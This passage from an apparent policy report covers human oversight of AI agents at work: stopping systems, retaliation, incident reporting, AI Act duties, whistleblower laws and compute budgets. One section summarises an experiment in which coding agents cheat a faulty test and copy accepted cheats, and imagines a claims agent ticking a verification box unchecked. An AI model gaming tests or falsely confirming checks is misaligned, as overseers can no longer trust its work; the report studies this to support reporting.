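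If each false alarm costs her €100 in lost bonus, she has good reason not to stop the system. Ten stops would save the insurer €18,000 on average but cost her €900. A reasonable-belief standard reduces this problem but does not remove it, because she can't be sure beforehand that a manager will find her suspicion reasonable.

A good-faith standard is too generous for some stops. Halting all 200 agents in the company, or an ambulance service's ranking system, can do much more damage, so the employer can fairly expect the worker's belief to be reasonable as well. Similarly, under US rail law, an employee who only reports a hazard needs good faith, but one who keeps equipment out of use must also meet the reasonable-person test.

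The Framework Directive's exception for carelessness would also be worth keeping. If the handler had stopped the agents and gone to lunch without asking anyone about the exclusion, the insurer could fairly object to the length of the delay. But she did ask, and underwriting took two hours to answer a simple question, so the delay was hardly her fault.

### Do workers use the right to stop?

Little solid evidence exists on how often workers stop a process when they are formally free to, and hardly any of it concerns AI agents. The better-known evidence comes from factories. A 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant reported that a worker pulled the cord to signal a problem nearly a dozen times a shift on average, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. But Toyota treated a pull as a normal part of the job, so the result may not carry over to an office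 where a stop is unusual and embarrassing.

A formal freedom to refuse can mean little when refusing lowers a worker's automated score. App-based drivers, for example, can usually decline a ride on the screen. Yet Simet and Bacciarelli write that, in Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted rides they considered unsafe because declining could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. This evidence is drivers' own testimony, collected by an organisation that campaigns for them, and it does not show how common the practice is.

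Workers who suffer retaliation often get little from the law. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that about a fifth of the complaints OSHA investigated ended in the worker's favour, mostly through settlements. The figure is old, and it combines complaints from workers who had refused to do something with complaints from workers who had reported something. It also doesn't show how many of the unsuccessful complaints were justified, or how many workers suffered retaliation but never complained.

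Short deadlines and long delays weaken the protection further. Under section 11(c), a worker has only 30 days to complain to OSHA and cannot bring her own lawsuit if the Labor Department declines to act. Under the rail law, she has 180 days to complain, can go to court herself if the department has not decided within 210 days, and may receive back pay with interest and up to $250,000 in punitive damages. Deemer and Cornwell refused their task in July 1974. The Supreme Court ruled in February 1980 but sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether they would get their six hours' pay.

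So the handler would be unwise to rely on winning a retaliation claim afterwards. A written policy that her manager knows about, and that her contract or a union agreement makes binding, is more likely to help her when she has to decide whether to stop the system.

### Does protection invite obstruction?

Whirlpool warned the Supreme Court that employees would abuse a right to walk off the job to harass their employers. Employers who introduce AI may have more reason to worry, since some workers dislike it and admit to sabotaging it. A handler who fears that the agents will replace her could stop them every day and claim each time that something looked wrong.

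Protection need not cover a worker who stops the system for a reason other than concern about what it is doing, and a good-faith standard excludes her. The insurer may be able to spot such stops in the system's log, for example if she halts the agents every Friday at four. It should also ask anyone who stops the system to write one line about what they saw. This takes less than a minute and makes a false reason easier to spot later, whereas a ten-page form would deter honest stops as well.

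An honest but anxious handler is a harder problem. Suppose she stops her agents for half an hour each day. In a month she makes 20 stops, delays 600 claims and never finds a fault. If one stop in ten is normally justified, a handler with ordinary judgement still has a 12% chance of 20 false alarms in a row. If 50 such handlers each made 20 stops in a month, the insurer should expect about six of them to find no faults by chance.

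The employer should therefore first find out what worries her. Perhaps the agents' notes are unclear, or nobody has told her which sums are normal. The employer could show her how to hold one doubtful payment instead of stopping everything. If she still can't do the job after proper training, it may move her to other work, but on the same pay and with written reasons. A manager could use "poor judgement" as a pretext, so someone outside the team should compare her record with those of handlers who stop less often and miss more faults.

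### How a target can punish a stop

An insurer that bans all retaliation can still have a bonus formula that penalizes a claims handler for stopping her AI agents. Suppose the agents settle 480 claims in an eight-hour day, or 9,600 in a month of 20 working days, and she earns a bonus if they reach 99% of that total, which is 9,504. One two-hour stop reduces the month's total to 9,480, so she loses the bonus even though nobody decided to punish her.

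Many retaliation laws are hard to apply here because they depend on why the employer acted. Section 11(c) bars discrimination "because of" a protected act, but a formula that counts settled claims gives the same result whoever stopped the agents. In *Whirlpool*, the Supreme Court described discrimination as treating an employee less favourably than others in a similar position. If the insurer adjusts targets when agents are down for maintenance but not when a handler stops them, the handler has a good comparison. If it never adjusts them, she may have none, even though she has just as strong a reason to leave a faulty agent running.

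Simet and Bacciarelli recount that Deliveroo's system cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been sick or on strike, and that a court in Bologna found this unlawful in 2020. An employer therefore can't always defend a penalty by pointing out that software applied the same rule to everyone. But the ruling concerned absences that the law already protects, and most countries don't give the same protection to workers who stop a claims agent.

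The remedy is to subtract the lost claims from the handler's monthly target. If the agents are off for two hours, the insurer takes out 120 claims, the target falls to 9,480, and she has met it in full. She also gains nothing by stopping them, since her score is the same as if they had run. The insurer should make the same correction wherever it uses the numbers, including team rankings, promotion decisions and the software that assigns shifts, because a handler who keeps her bonus but drops ten places on the office leaderboard will still hesitate to stop the agents again.

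## Reporting AI incidents and near misses without punishment

A claims handler who stops her AI agents because they are misreading a policy protects only the customers in her own queue. If her insurer has 49 other handlers, their agents are probably misreading the same wording and will keep making wrong payments until she reports the problem. But her manager will then learn that wrong payments went out for two hours while she was in charge. An employer that wants to hear about faults has to let her report her own mistakes without being punished for them.

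### Hazards, near misses and incidents

Harm from an AI system at work includes lost money, lost data and wrongly refused claims as well as injuries. With that in mind, a worker who runs AI can report three things:

- A **hazard** is a condition that could lead to harm, although nothing has gone wrong yet. The insurer has changed a policy, and nobody has checked whether the agents use the new wording.
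- A **near miss** is a fault that could have caused harm but did not. An agent proposes a payment that the policy no longer covers, and the handler refuses it.
- An **incident** is an event in which the system's action or failure did cause harm. The payment goes out.

The event is still an incident even if the bank returns the money that afternoon, because the classification should not depend on how well somebody fixed the harm.

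Often only luck separates a near miss from an incident. The same agent made the same mistake in both examples, but the handler happened to open only one of the two files. European aviation law therefore puts near misses and incidents in one category. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines an "occurrence" as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if nobody corrected it.

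### Who should receive the report

| Recipient | What the recipient can do | Who usually reports |
|---|---|---|
| The employer | Warn colleagues, cut the agents' access, repay customers | The worker |
| The vendor | Repair the software and warn other customers | The employer |
| A regulator | Order changes and warn a whole industry | The employer, or a worker whose employer won't |
| The public | Put pressure on the company, protect themselves | The company, journalists, or a worker at her own risk |

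A handler should report most faults to her employer first, since it can act within minutes. The vendor also needs a report of any fault that might be in its software, because other insurers run the same agents. But the handler should not have to send that report herself, because the file may contain a customer's bank details or medical history, which somebody has to remove first.

Public disclosure is the riskiest for an employee, who lacks the freedom that Replit's customer had as head of his own company.

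### What a useful report contains

"The AI paid a claim wrongly" is too little for anyone to act on. A useful report on the same fault might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Settling claims for burst pipes |
| Permissions | Could pay up to €2,000 without approval |
| Output | Recommended €1,450 and cited a clause that the insurer had withdrawn |
| Action taken | The agent paid at 10:42; the handler stopped all four agents at 10:50 |
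| How she noticed | She looked up the clause for a different customer |
| Time available to check | 60 claims an hour, with time to read 20; she had not opened this file |

The permissions show how much worse the fault could have been, and the way she noticed it shows whether any safeguard worked. She found the error by chance, so no safeguard caught it.

A manager is most likely to leave out the last item, because it implicates the employer. Without it, the report shows that a handler missed an error, but not that the insurer gave her time to read only a third of the files. Software can fill in most of the other items from the logs, so the handler should need only a few minutes to complete the report. It can also include the agent's own explanation of what went wrong, labelled as written afterwards by a language model.

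### How aviation got pilots to report

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that that airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

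The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It could also suspend a pilot's licence, which made it an awkward place to send a confession. By August it had agreed that NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, would receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a report goes through these steps:

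1. A pilot, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of what happened, with a strip that carries the sender's name.
2. NASA checks whether it describes a crime or an accident. Those reports go to the authorities with the names still on them.
3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy.
4. NASA deletes any other details that could identify the people involved.
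5. If the hazard is urgent, it alerts the FAA and others who need to know.

The FAA promises not to use these reports in enforcement, except for information about crimes or accidents. It also offers limited immunity for violations that it discovers some other way. It may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend the licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
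- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot filed a report, so a pilot gains something by filing even if the FAA already knows about the mistake. Most reporting schemes offer no such benefit.

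An insurer could copy the FAA's waiver but require reports much sooner than ten days, because a claims handler's AI agents settle 480 claims in a working day. The handler also needs protection from discipline by her employer, which the waiver doesn't provide because it covers only penalties from the regulator.

### Just culture

Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, engineers, controllers and some other staff must report significant occurrences within 72 hours, and anyone in aviation may report smaller ones, including hazards. The regulation does bar employers from putting people at a disadvantage because of what a reporter disclosed. This protection extends to colleagues mentioned in the report, so a worker can describe what happened without getting them into trouble.

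Under what the regulation calls "just culture", employers do not punish front-line staff for acts and decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but do not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. Staff lose protection only if they commit wilful misconduct, or if they show "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", fail profoundly in their professional duty of care, and cause foreseeable damage or a serious threat to safety.

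Several other requirements would suit an AI workplace without changes. The people who handle reports must work independently and pass on names only when absolutely necessary for an investigation. The employer must consult staff representatives before it writes its just-culture rules. It must also regularly tell staff what it has done about the problems they reported, because workers who never hear back will probably stop reporting.

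### What the reports achieved

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. NASA credits it with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents these changes prevented.

There is decent evidence that reporting increased under the EU's new aviation regulation, but much weaker evidence that this made flying safer. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) found that the EU's central database received 291,458 reports in 2019, up from just over 200,000 in 2015. The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect. The Commission could not separate the regulation's effect from everything else that airlines and regulators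 were doing, and claimed only that the regulation had probably contributed to the fall.

Voluntary reports are also a poor guide to how often things go wrong. In February 2026, pilots sent 69% of ASRS's reports and mechanics sent 3%. This does not mean that mechanics make few mistakes, since pilots may notice more, have more to lose or be more used to the form. Controllers also sent only 3%, but they have a separate reporting programme.

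The same bias would affect reports about AI. Under the earlier assumptions, the handler's agents make 1.2 errors an hour and she finds 0.32 an hour, so she can report about a quarter of them. If the insurer gives her more time, she will report more errors even though the agents are no worse. The insurer should use her reports to learn what kinds of fault exist, and random audits to measure how common they are. It shouldn't set a target for fewer reports.

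### What the AI Act requires employers to report

Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission reproduces in full, gives employers that use high-risk systems three duties:

- They must monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider.
- If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend its use.
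- If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague.

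Suppose an ambulance dispatcher notices that an AI system ranks stroke patients too low. If a patient has died because of it, the service must report a serious incident. If she moved every call up by hand in time, nobody was harmed and there was no serious incident. The service may still have to report a risk and suspend the system if it has "reason to consider" that a risk exists, but it will have such a reason only if the dispatcher tells somebody. Article 26(5) does not require a channel for her to do so, and an employer that never asks its staff about faults may have less to report.

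artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* contains the matching duty for providers, who must report serious incidents to the authorities. In ordinary cases they have at most 15 days after learning of one. If an employer cannot reach the provider, Article 26(5) makes it follow Article 73 itself.

The two articles have different starting dates. Article 26 follows the postponed timetable for high-risk systems, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so under the amended *Article 113* it applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have also been postponed to the later dates. A provider could argue that it has nothing to report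 until then.

Guidance is also late. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form in September 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline, updated after the July amendments, lists no final version. Hunton, another law firm, reports that the draft counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions. Employers could already use that list in their internal reporting forms.

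Neither article covers the forklift whose AI failed to brake for a pedestrian, because the European Union's July amendments removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. The act therefore does not require the warehouse to tell the forklift's maker about the near miss.

### OSHA protects reports of injuries

US law has a clear rule on internal reporting, 29 CFR 1904.35, but it covers only work-related injuries and illnesses. Employers must have a reasonable procedure for reporting them and tell every employee about it. A procedure is not reasonable if it would discourage a reasonable employee from reporting accurately. OSHA's examples include making employees travel a long way to report, or report the same injury several times to different levels of management. Employers may not dismiss or discriminate against employees for reporting.

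This rule therefore gives a handler a protected way to report a strained wrist, but not to report that her agents sent €45,000 to the wrong person. The test would work just as well for AI faults, though. An insurer would fail it by making her fill in separate forms for her manager, the IT department and compliance.

### Whom whistleblower laws leave out

Whistleblower laws matter when a worker goes outside the company, or internally reports something her employer would rather not hear. Recent AI laws and bills focus mostly on AI developers.

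The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects the widest range of people. It covers workers at almost any employer, including contractors and former staff, if they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. Companies with 50 or more workers must provide an internal channel. But the directive only covers reports about breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection, and since August 2026 breaches of the AI Act. A claims agent that overpays for ceilings is probably breaking none of these rules, while one that systematically refuses valid claims might be, and the handler would need to know some law to tell the difference. If she goes public, she is generally protected only if she first reported to the authorities without result or if there is an urgent danger to the public.

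California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects a narrower group of people. Its whistleblower rules cover only employees of companies that develop the largest AI models, and only those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees are protected when they report a breach of the act or a danger from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An insurer's staff are not covered because their employer doesn't develop such models. California's general whistleblower law protects them when they report suspected violations of law, but not ordinary mistakes.

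U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, which would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or "AI violations". As of June 2026, the bill had not moved since its referral to a committee on 15 May 2025, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. It lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

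It is unclear whether the bill would protect an insurer's staff. When Senator Chuck Grassley's office welcomed a letter of support from 22 groups, it described the bill as protecting "those developing and deploying AI". An insurer that runs claims agents is deploying AI in the ordinary sense. But *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also from his office, refers to "current and former AI employees" and to restrictive contracts at AI companies, which suggests that the sponsors were thinking of people who build AI. Even if the bill covers claims handlers, it might not protect one who reports that an agent misread a policy, because that error is not a security vulnerability and may not have violated any law.

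| Law or bill | Does it cover an insurer's staff? | Does it cover a misread policy? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Only if the error breaches EU law in a listed field |
| California SB 53 | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Unclear | Probably not |

These limits make sense for laws about wrongdoing, but a worker who reports an unintended fault in a useful tool is not accusing anyone. She should have protection closer to aviation's rule, which covers routine reports whether or not anyone broke the law, so that she does not need a whistleblower statute.

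### The reporter who approved without reading

Suppose the insurer's agents need the handler's approval for large payments. An agent misplaces a decimal point and requests a payment of €14,500 on an invoice for €1,450. The handler clicks "approve" without opening the file. A week later she notices the mistake and reports the incident, which she caused as much as the agent did.

Under just culture, the outcome depends on how she came to skip the file:

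| Circumstances | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The insurer sends her 60 requests an hour, and she has time to read 20 | Protected. She did what the workload required |
| She gets 12 requests an hour and skipped one while on the phone | Protected. She was careless, but not grossly negligent |
| She gets 12 an hour and approved a whole afternoon's requests while watching football | Not protected |

Safety specialists often ask whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing in the handler's place. In the first row nearly anyone would have, and punishing her would leave the next handler with the same problem. The last row resembles the case of the Uber test driver who watched a television programme. Even there, the insurer should treat her better if she reported it than if she kept quiet.

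People will disagree about the second row. OSHA (2016) is stricter with workers who report injuries than European aviation law is. An employer may discipline an employee who broke a legitimate safety rule, but may not discipline anyone simply for reporting. Under that approach, an insurer that requires handlers to open every file could warn a handler who reports breaking the rule, provided that it also warns colleagues who break it without reporting anything.

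That is fair to her compared with her colleagues, but it gives her a good reason to stay silent. If auditors re-examine 5% of approvals, her chance of a warning is about 5% if she says nothing and close to 100% if she reports. If she stays silent, the customer might never return the money, and the insurer would not learn that its agents misplace decimal points.

So the insurer should drop the warning in the second row. It could also follow the FAA and waive discipline even if an auditor finds the error independently, as long as she reported it by the end of the next working day after she noticed it. The insurer can still retrain her. If she reports a fifth unread approval in a month, it can move her to other work, since just culture does not require an employer to keep someone in a job she cannot do.

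### Why a small fault can matter

An agent's shortcut is worth reporting even when it does no harm, because other agents may copy it, as Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to bypass tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Of those who saw a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

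In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still went on to cheat. A one-line note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings worked much better if they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat before the system had accepted it, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came afterward. In networks of 256 agents, warnings held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent.

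Claims agents could behave similarly if they use settled files as examples. Suppose the payment system requires a ticked box to confirm that somebody has compared the photographs with the invoice. One agent ticks the box without opening the photographs, and the payment goes through. The claim was valid, so nobody loses anything. But other agents may find that file and do the same, including on claims where the photographs would have shown a problem. If the handler reports the first false tick, the insurer can correct or remove the file before other agents copy it.

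Vaid also found that cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The drop from 70% to 39% is a reason to restart the agents after a report, as well as correcting the file.

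The experiments are a limited guide to an insurance office. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Most experiments used a single model, and the models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The warnings came from other agents, so the results don't show how well agents would respond to a human's report. They do show that the immediate harm from a fault can be a bad measure of whether it should be reported.

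### Legal exposure and confidentiality

Company lawyers may object that somebody could use any report in court. They are right that protection usually does not cover civil claims. Under Regulation 376/2014, national law governs third parties' right to sue, although member states may extend the protection. US courts can also order companies to hand over internal records.

The worst document for an insurer is one showing that it knew about a fault and did nothing, such as forty reports of the same error with no repair. An insurer that never asked for reports would not have that record, but it would still have the payment logs, the customers' complaints and a fault that was still running. Reports can also stick to facts and leave out opinions about blame. US injury records already work this way. According to eCFR's *Recording and Reporting Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (2025), recording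 an injury does not mean that the employer or employee was at fault.

Confidentiality is harder to provide inside a company than for NASA. The European Commission found that people in small aviation firms could often work out who was involved from the circumstances alone. An AI report has the same problem even at a large insurer, because the agent's number identifies the handler who runs it. Removing her name would hide little, so she has to rely mainly on the promise not to punish her.

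A scheme covering many insurers could offer real anonymity and would let one company learn from another's near miss. NASA already runs a version of its Aviation Safety Reporting System for railways, under agreements between the rail regulator and individual carriers. An insurers' scheme would need a host that has no power over the reporters and sells them nothing, which rules out the insurance regulator and the AI vendors.

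### Too many reports

Every wrong output that a handler catches is technically a near miss. An insurer with 50 handlers who each find 0.32 errors an hour would have 128 near misses in an eight-hour day. NASA (2025) estimates that an ASRS report takes half an hour to write. At that rate, writing the reports would take 64 hours a day, or 16% of the handlers' working time, not counting the time needed to read them.

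Aviation has not fully solved the problem of analysing the reports it collects. Some European authorities told the Commission that collecting and processing reports left them little time to analyse them. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System needs expert staff to screen thousands of reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

An insurer can manage with two levels of reporting. For a routine error, the handler corrects the payment and picks a cause from a short list, which takes a few seconds and lets an analyst spot a sudden rise in one category. She writes a full report when the fault is new to her, when it got past a safeguard, when the agent broke a rule, or when it could have been much worse. If each handler writes one full report a week, the insurer gets ten a day, which one or two people could read properly. Writing them should count as oversight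 time, because otherwise each report will reduce her bonus.

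## Fair access to AI tools and computing budgets

A claims handler's bonus also depends on how much AI her employer lets her use. If the insurer switches off her AI agents at 2 p.m. to save money but doesn't lower her target, she will miss it however well she works.

### How AI companies charge for use

AI companies mostly charge businesses by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of a word long. They charge for both input and output text, and better models cost more. In July 2026, a million input tokens cost $5 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $10 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Human Resources Director's *Atlassian introduces new 'AI wallets' to employees* (2026).

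*Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026), an opinion piece written with the chairman of a robotics company, estimates that 30 questions a day from an office worker cost about $6 a month. Agents cost far more because they call the model again at every step, and each call normally includes everything they have read so far. An agent that takes ten steps over a 10,000-token claim file sends at least 100,000 tokens. At an average price of €5 per million tokens, that is €0.50 a claim, or €64 a day for a handler who settles 16 claims an hour for eight hours.

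Many employers did not notice this while they paid a flat fee. On GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, a quick question and an agent session of several hours could cost the same. GitHub ended that on 1 June, when it began charging for tokens (GitHub, 2026). Each business customer now gets a monthly pool of credits and can set budgets for teams and individuals. Users who ran out could previously continue with a cheaper model, but now they have to stop unless the company pays for more.

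Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, reports that agents have tripled companies' AI bills even though the price per token has fallen sharply. Most companies are over their AI budgets, according to McKinsey.

### From leaderboards to caps

Early in 2026 some large companies were still rewarding heavy AI use. Meta had told its staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" that year, and an employee built a leaderboard of the 250 colleagues who used the most tokens. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the top user averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

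According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, Amazon employees created a similar ranking called Kirorank. Some employees gave agents pointless tasks to climb it, and the company closed it after costs rose. A senior vice president told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. In Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026), Amazon said it closed the ranking because it had served its purpose of encouraging adoption.

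In June, Meta warned roughly 6,000 employees that its internal AI use was on course to cost billions in 2026. The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* reports that employees and teams previously could not see or control how much they used, and that Meta plans token budgets from 2027. Uber had encouraged staff to use as much AI as possible and spent its whole AI budget in four months (Cox, 2026, *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*). It then introduced a monthly cap of $1,500 (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*).

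AI spending caps vary widely. Atlassian, an Australian software company, gives research and development staff between $500 and $2,000 a month, depending on their role. Their use stops at the limit, but they can ask for more. Atlassian describes the scheme as an increase. Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Apple lowered the daily cap for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October and may lower it to $100 for some teams. Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026) reports that other Apple teams have a cap of $25 a day.

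The lowest figure is from Accenture, a consulting firm. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) describes a leaked announcement that the firm would centrally fund $29 a month per person for Claude from 1 October. Some affected employees had been spending up to $1,000. They may still spend more than $29 if they find a project to charge it to, and staff on a premium plan get $250 a week. In a statement quoted in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026), Accenture denies that it has put a firm limit on access. That describes the policy accurately, but an employee who cannot find a project to charge is still limited to $29 a month.

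Over a month with 21 working days, an Apple engineer's $200 a day adds up to $4,200, about 145 times Accenture's central allowance. Whether either sum is fair depends on what the employer expects its staff to produce with it.

### When a target depends on compute

Suppose the insurer caps the handler's compute budget at €40 a day. That pays for 80 claims, which take her five hours. She works by hand for the other three hours, at five claims an hour, and settles 15 more. Her total is 95, but her target is still 128, which dates from when her agents ran all day.

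The argument from control applies here with little change, because the insurer set both the cap and the target and she cannot change either. It should either pay for the other €24 of compute or lower the target to 95. Otherwise, it will rate her performance as poor when its own saving on compute caused the shortfall.

The same goes for an employer that judges people on how they use AI. In February, eight months before its new funding rule, Accenture reportedly began requiring senior staff to use AI or risk losing promotions. A firm can sensibly want people to use AI and also to spend less on it. But before a manager marks down a consultant for using too little AI, he should check whether she had any budget left.

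Like tight access limits, a cap without a matching target can push workers towards unapproved tools, such as a personal chatbot account they pay for themselves.

### The case for funding the best users

Employers have long given workers different tools. A firm buys its video editors faster computers than its receptionists, and few people would call that unfair. The employer also pays for the compute, and would waste some of it by dividing it evenly among workers.

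Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens but was "5x to 10x more productive", and that such people should have no limit. If the figure is right, capping that engineer's spending to fund average colleagues would be a poor use of money, and the colleagues might lose too if the company did worse.

It is hard to tell who the best users are. Bosworth himself later wrote that token use alone does not measure impact. Accenture's *AI is on your P&L* (2026) found that fewer than 10% of users and workflows account for the vast majority of the bill in nearly every deployment it examined, but that does not show they produce most of the value. One of Accenture's AI leads said in leaked audio obtained by 404 Media that the firm's non-engineers were driving token use. 404 Media describes a lot of that use as converting PDFs into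 slides.

Past output is an unreliable measure of ability if it depended on past budgets. Suppose two claims handlers are equally good, but one has a computing budget of €64 a day and settles 128 claims, while the other has €40 a day and settles 95. If their insurer gives next year's money to whoever settled the most claims, the first handler will get it, and her lead will grow.

An employer can still give larger budgets to the workers it favours. It can give one engineer unlimited tokens and another almost none, provided that it does not judge the second as if both had the same budget.

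### Who gains from AI tools

The best-known evidence suggests that novices gain most from AI tools. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during chats. Workers with access resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

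In 2025, METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced open-source programmers who knew their projects well. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is probably weak evidence about current agents. Employers could still be misled if they measure return by asking people how much time AI saves them, since these programmers misjudged it.

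Neither study tested people who run several agents at once, and experts may well do better at that because they can split up a job sensibly and spot a wrong answer quickly. But Cohen describes three people from a business team who built their first website in three days. An agency had quoted $60,000, and the tokens cost a few hundred dollars. This is an anecdote from an executive with an interest in AI, although it fits the idea that AI helps people most with things they could not do before.

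An employer that gives its whole AI computing budget to its top performers may be choosing the people whom AI helps least. To find out, it would have to measure how much each person improves with AI, and few employers do. Accenture admits that the value of open-ended use is harder to isolate than the value of automating a defined process.

### Four standards of fairness

An employer could divide its compute in at least four ways:

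- equal amounts, where everyone gets the same sum
- need of the task, where each person gets what her work takes
- measured return, where money goes wherever it adds the most value
- a guaranteed minimum, where everyone gets enough to meet a normal target and the employer distributes the rest as it likes

Suppose an insurer has an AI budget of €320 a day for four claims handlers. The novice settles small claims and needs €40. The expert handles house fires, whose files run to hundreds of pages, and needs €120. A blind handler settles 128 ordinary claims and needs €128, because she also has AI describe the photographs and read out scanned invoices, which doubles the cost of each claim. The part-timer works mornings and needs €32.

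| Standard | Novice | Expert | Blind handler | Part-timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | €80, twice what she needs | €80, enough for two thirds of her files | €80, enough for five eighths of her claims | €80, two and a half times what she needs |
| Need of the task | €40 | €120 | €64 or €128, depending on whose need counts | €32 |
| Measured return | A lot if the insurer measures improvement, little if it measures output | A lot if it measures output | Little, because each claim costs double | Little if it compares monthly totals |
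| Guaranteed minimum | Enough for her target, and some practice | Enough for normal files; she applies for more | Enough for her claims and her access to them | Enough for half a day |

Equal amounts leave €88 unused with two handlers while the other two run out, even though the split looks fair. Pooling the money, which GitHub now offers, would fix most of that. Equal amounts make more sense where everybody does the same work and nobody knows yet what AI is good for, since people need some freedom to try it.

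Dividing compute by need works much better, as long as the insurer counts the worker's needs as well as the claim's. An insurer that looks only at the file would allot €0.50 of compute to a burst-pipe claim, but the blind handler needs €1 because she can't see the file. Somebody also has to judge need, and people will exaggerate theirs. In some of Accenture's environments, employees send hundreds of requests a day to lift their individual limits.

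She fares worst when access is allocated by measured return, because her claims look expensive beside her colleagues'. A fairer measure would compare what she can do with and without the tool, and she might come first on that measure. Measured return is useful for choosing between projects, but it is dangerous to use it to decide who gets to do their job properly.

A guaranteed minimum seems the best basis for an employer's duty. It protects everyone's ability to meet a normal target and leaves the employer free to spend the rest of the budget on its experts. Waterschoot recommends something close to this, with a base for everyone and project money on top. But the employer should define the minimum by the work it covers, not by a dollar amount. Accenture's $29 would cover almost five times what Cohen's typical office worker uses, but less than 6% of what a colleague with $500 of usage needs.

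### Who gets to use AI now

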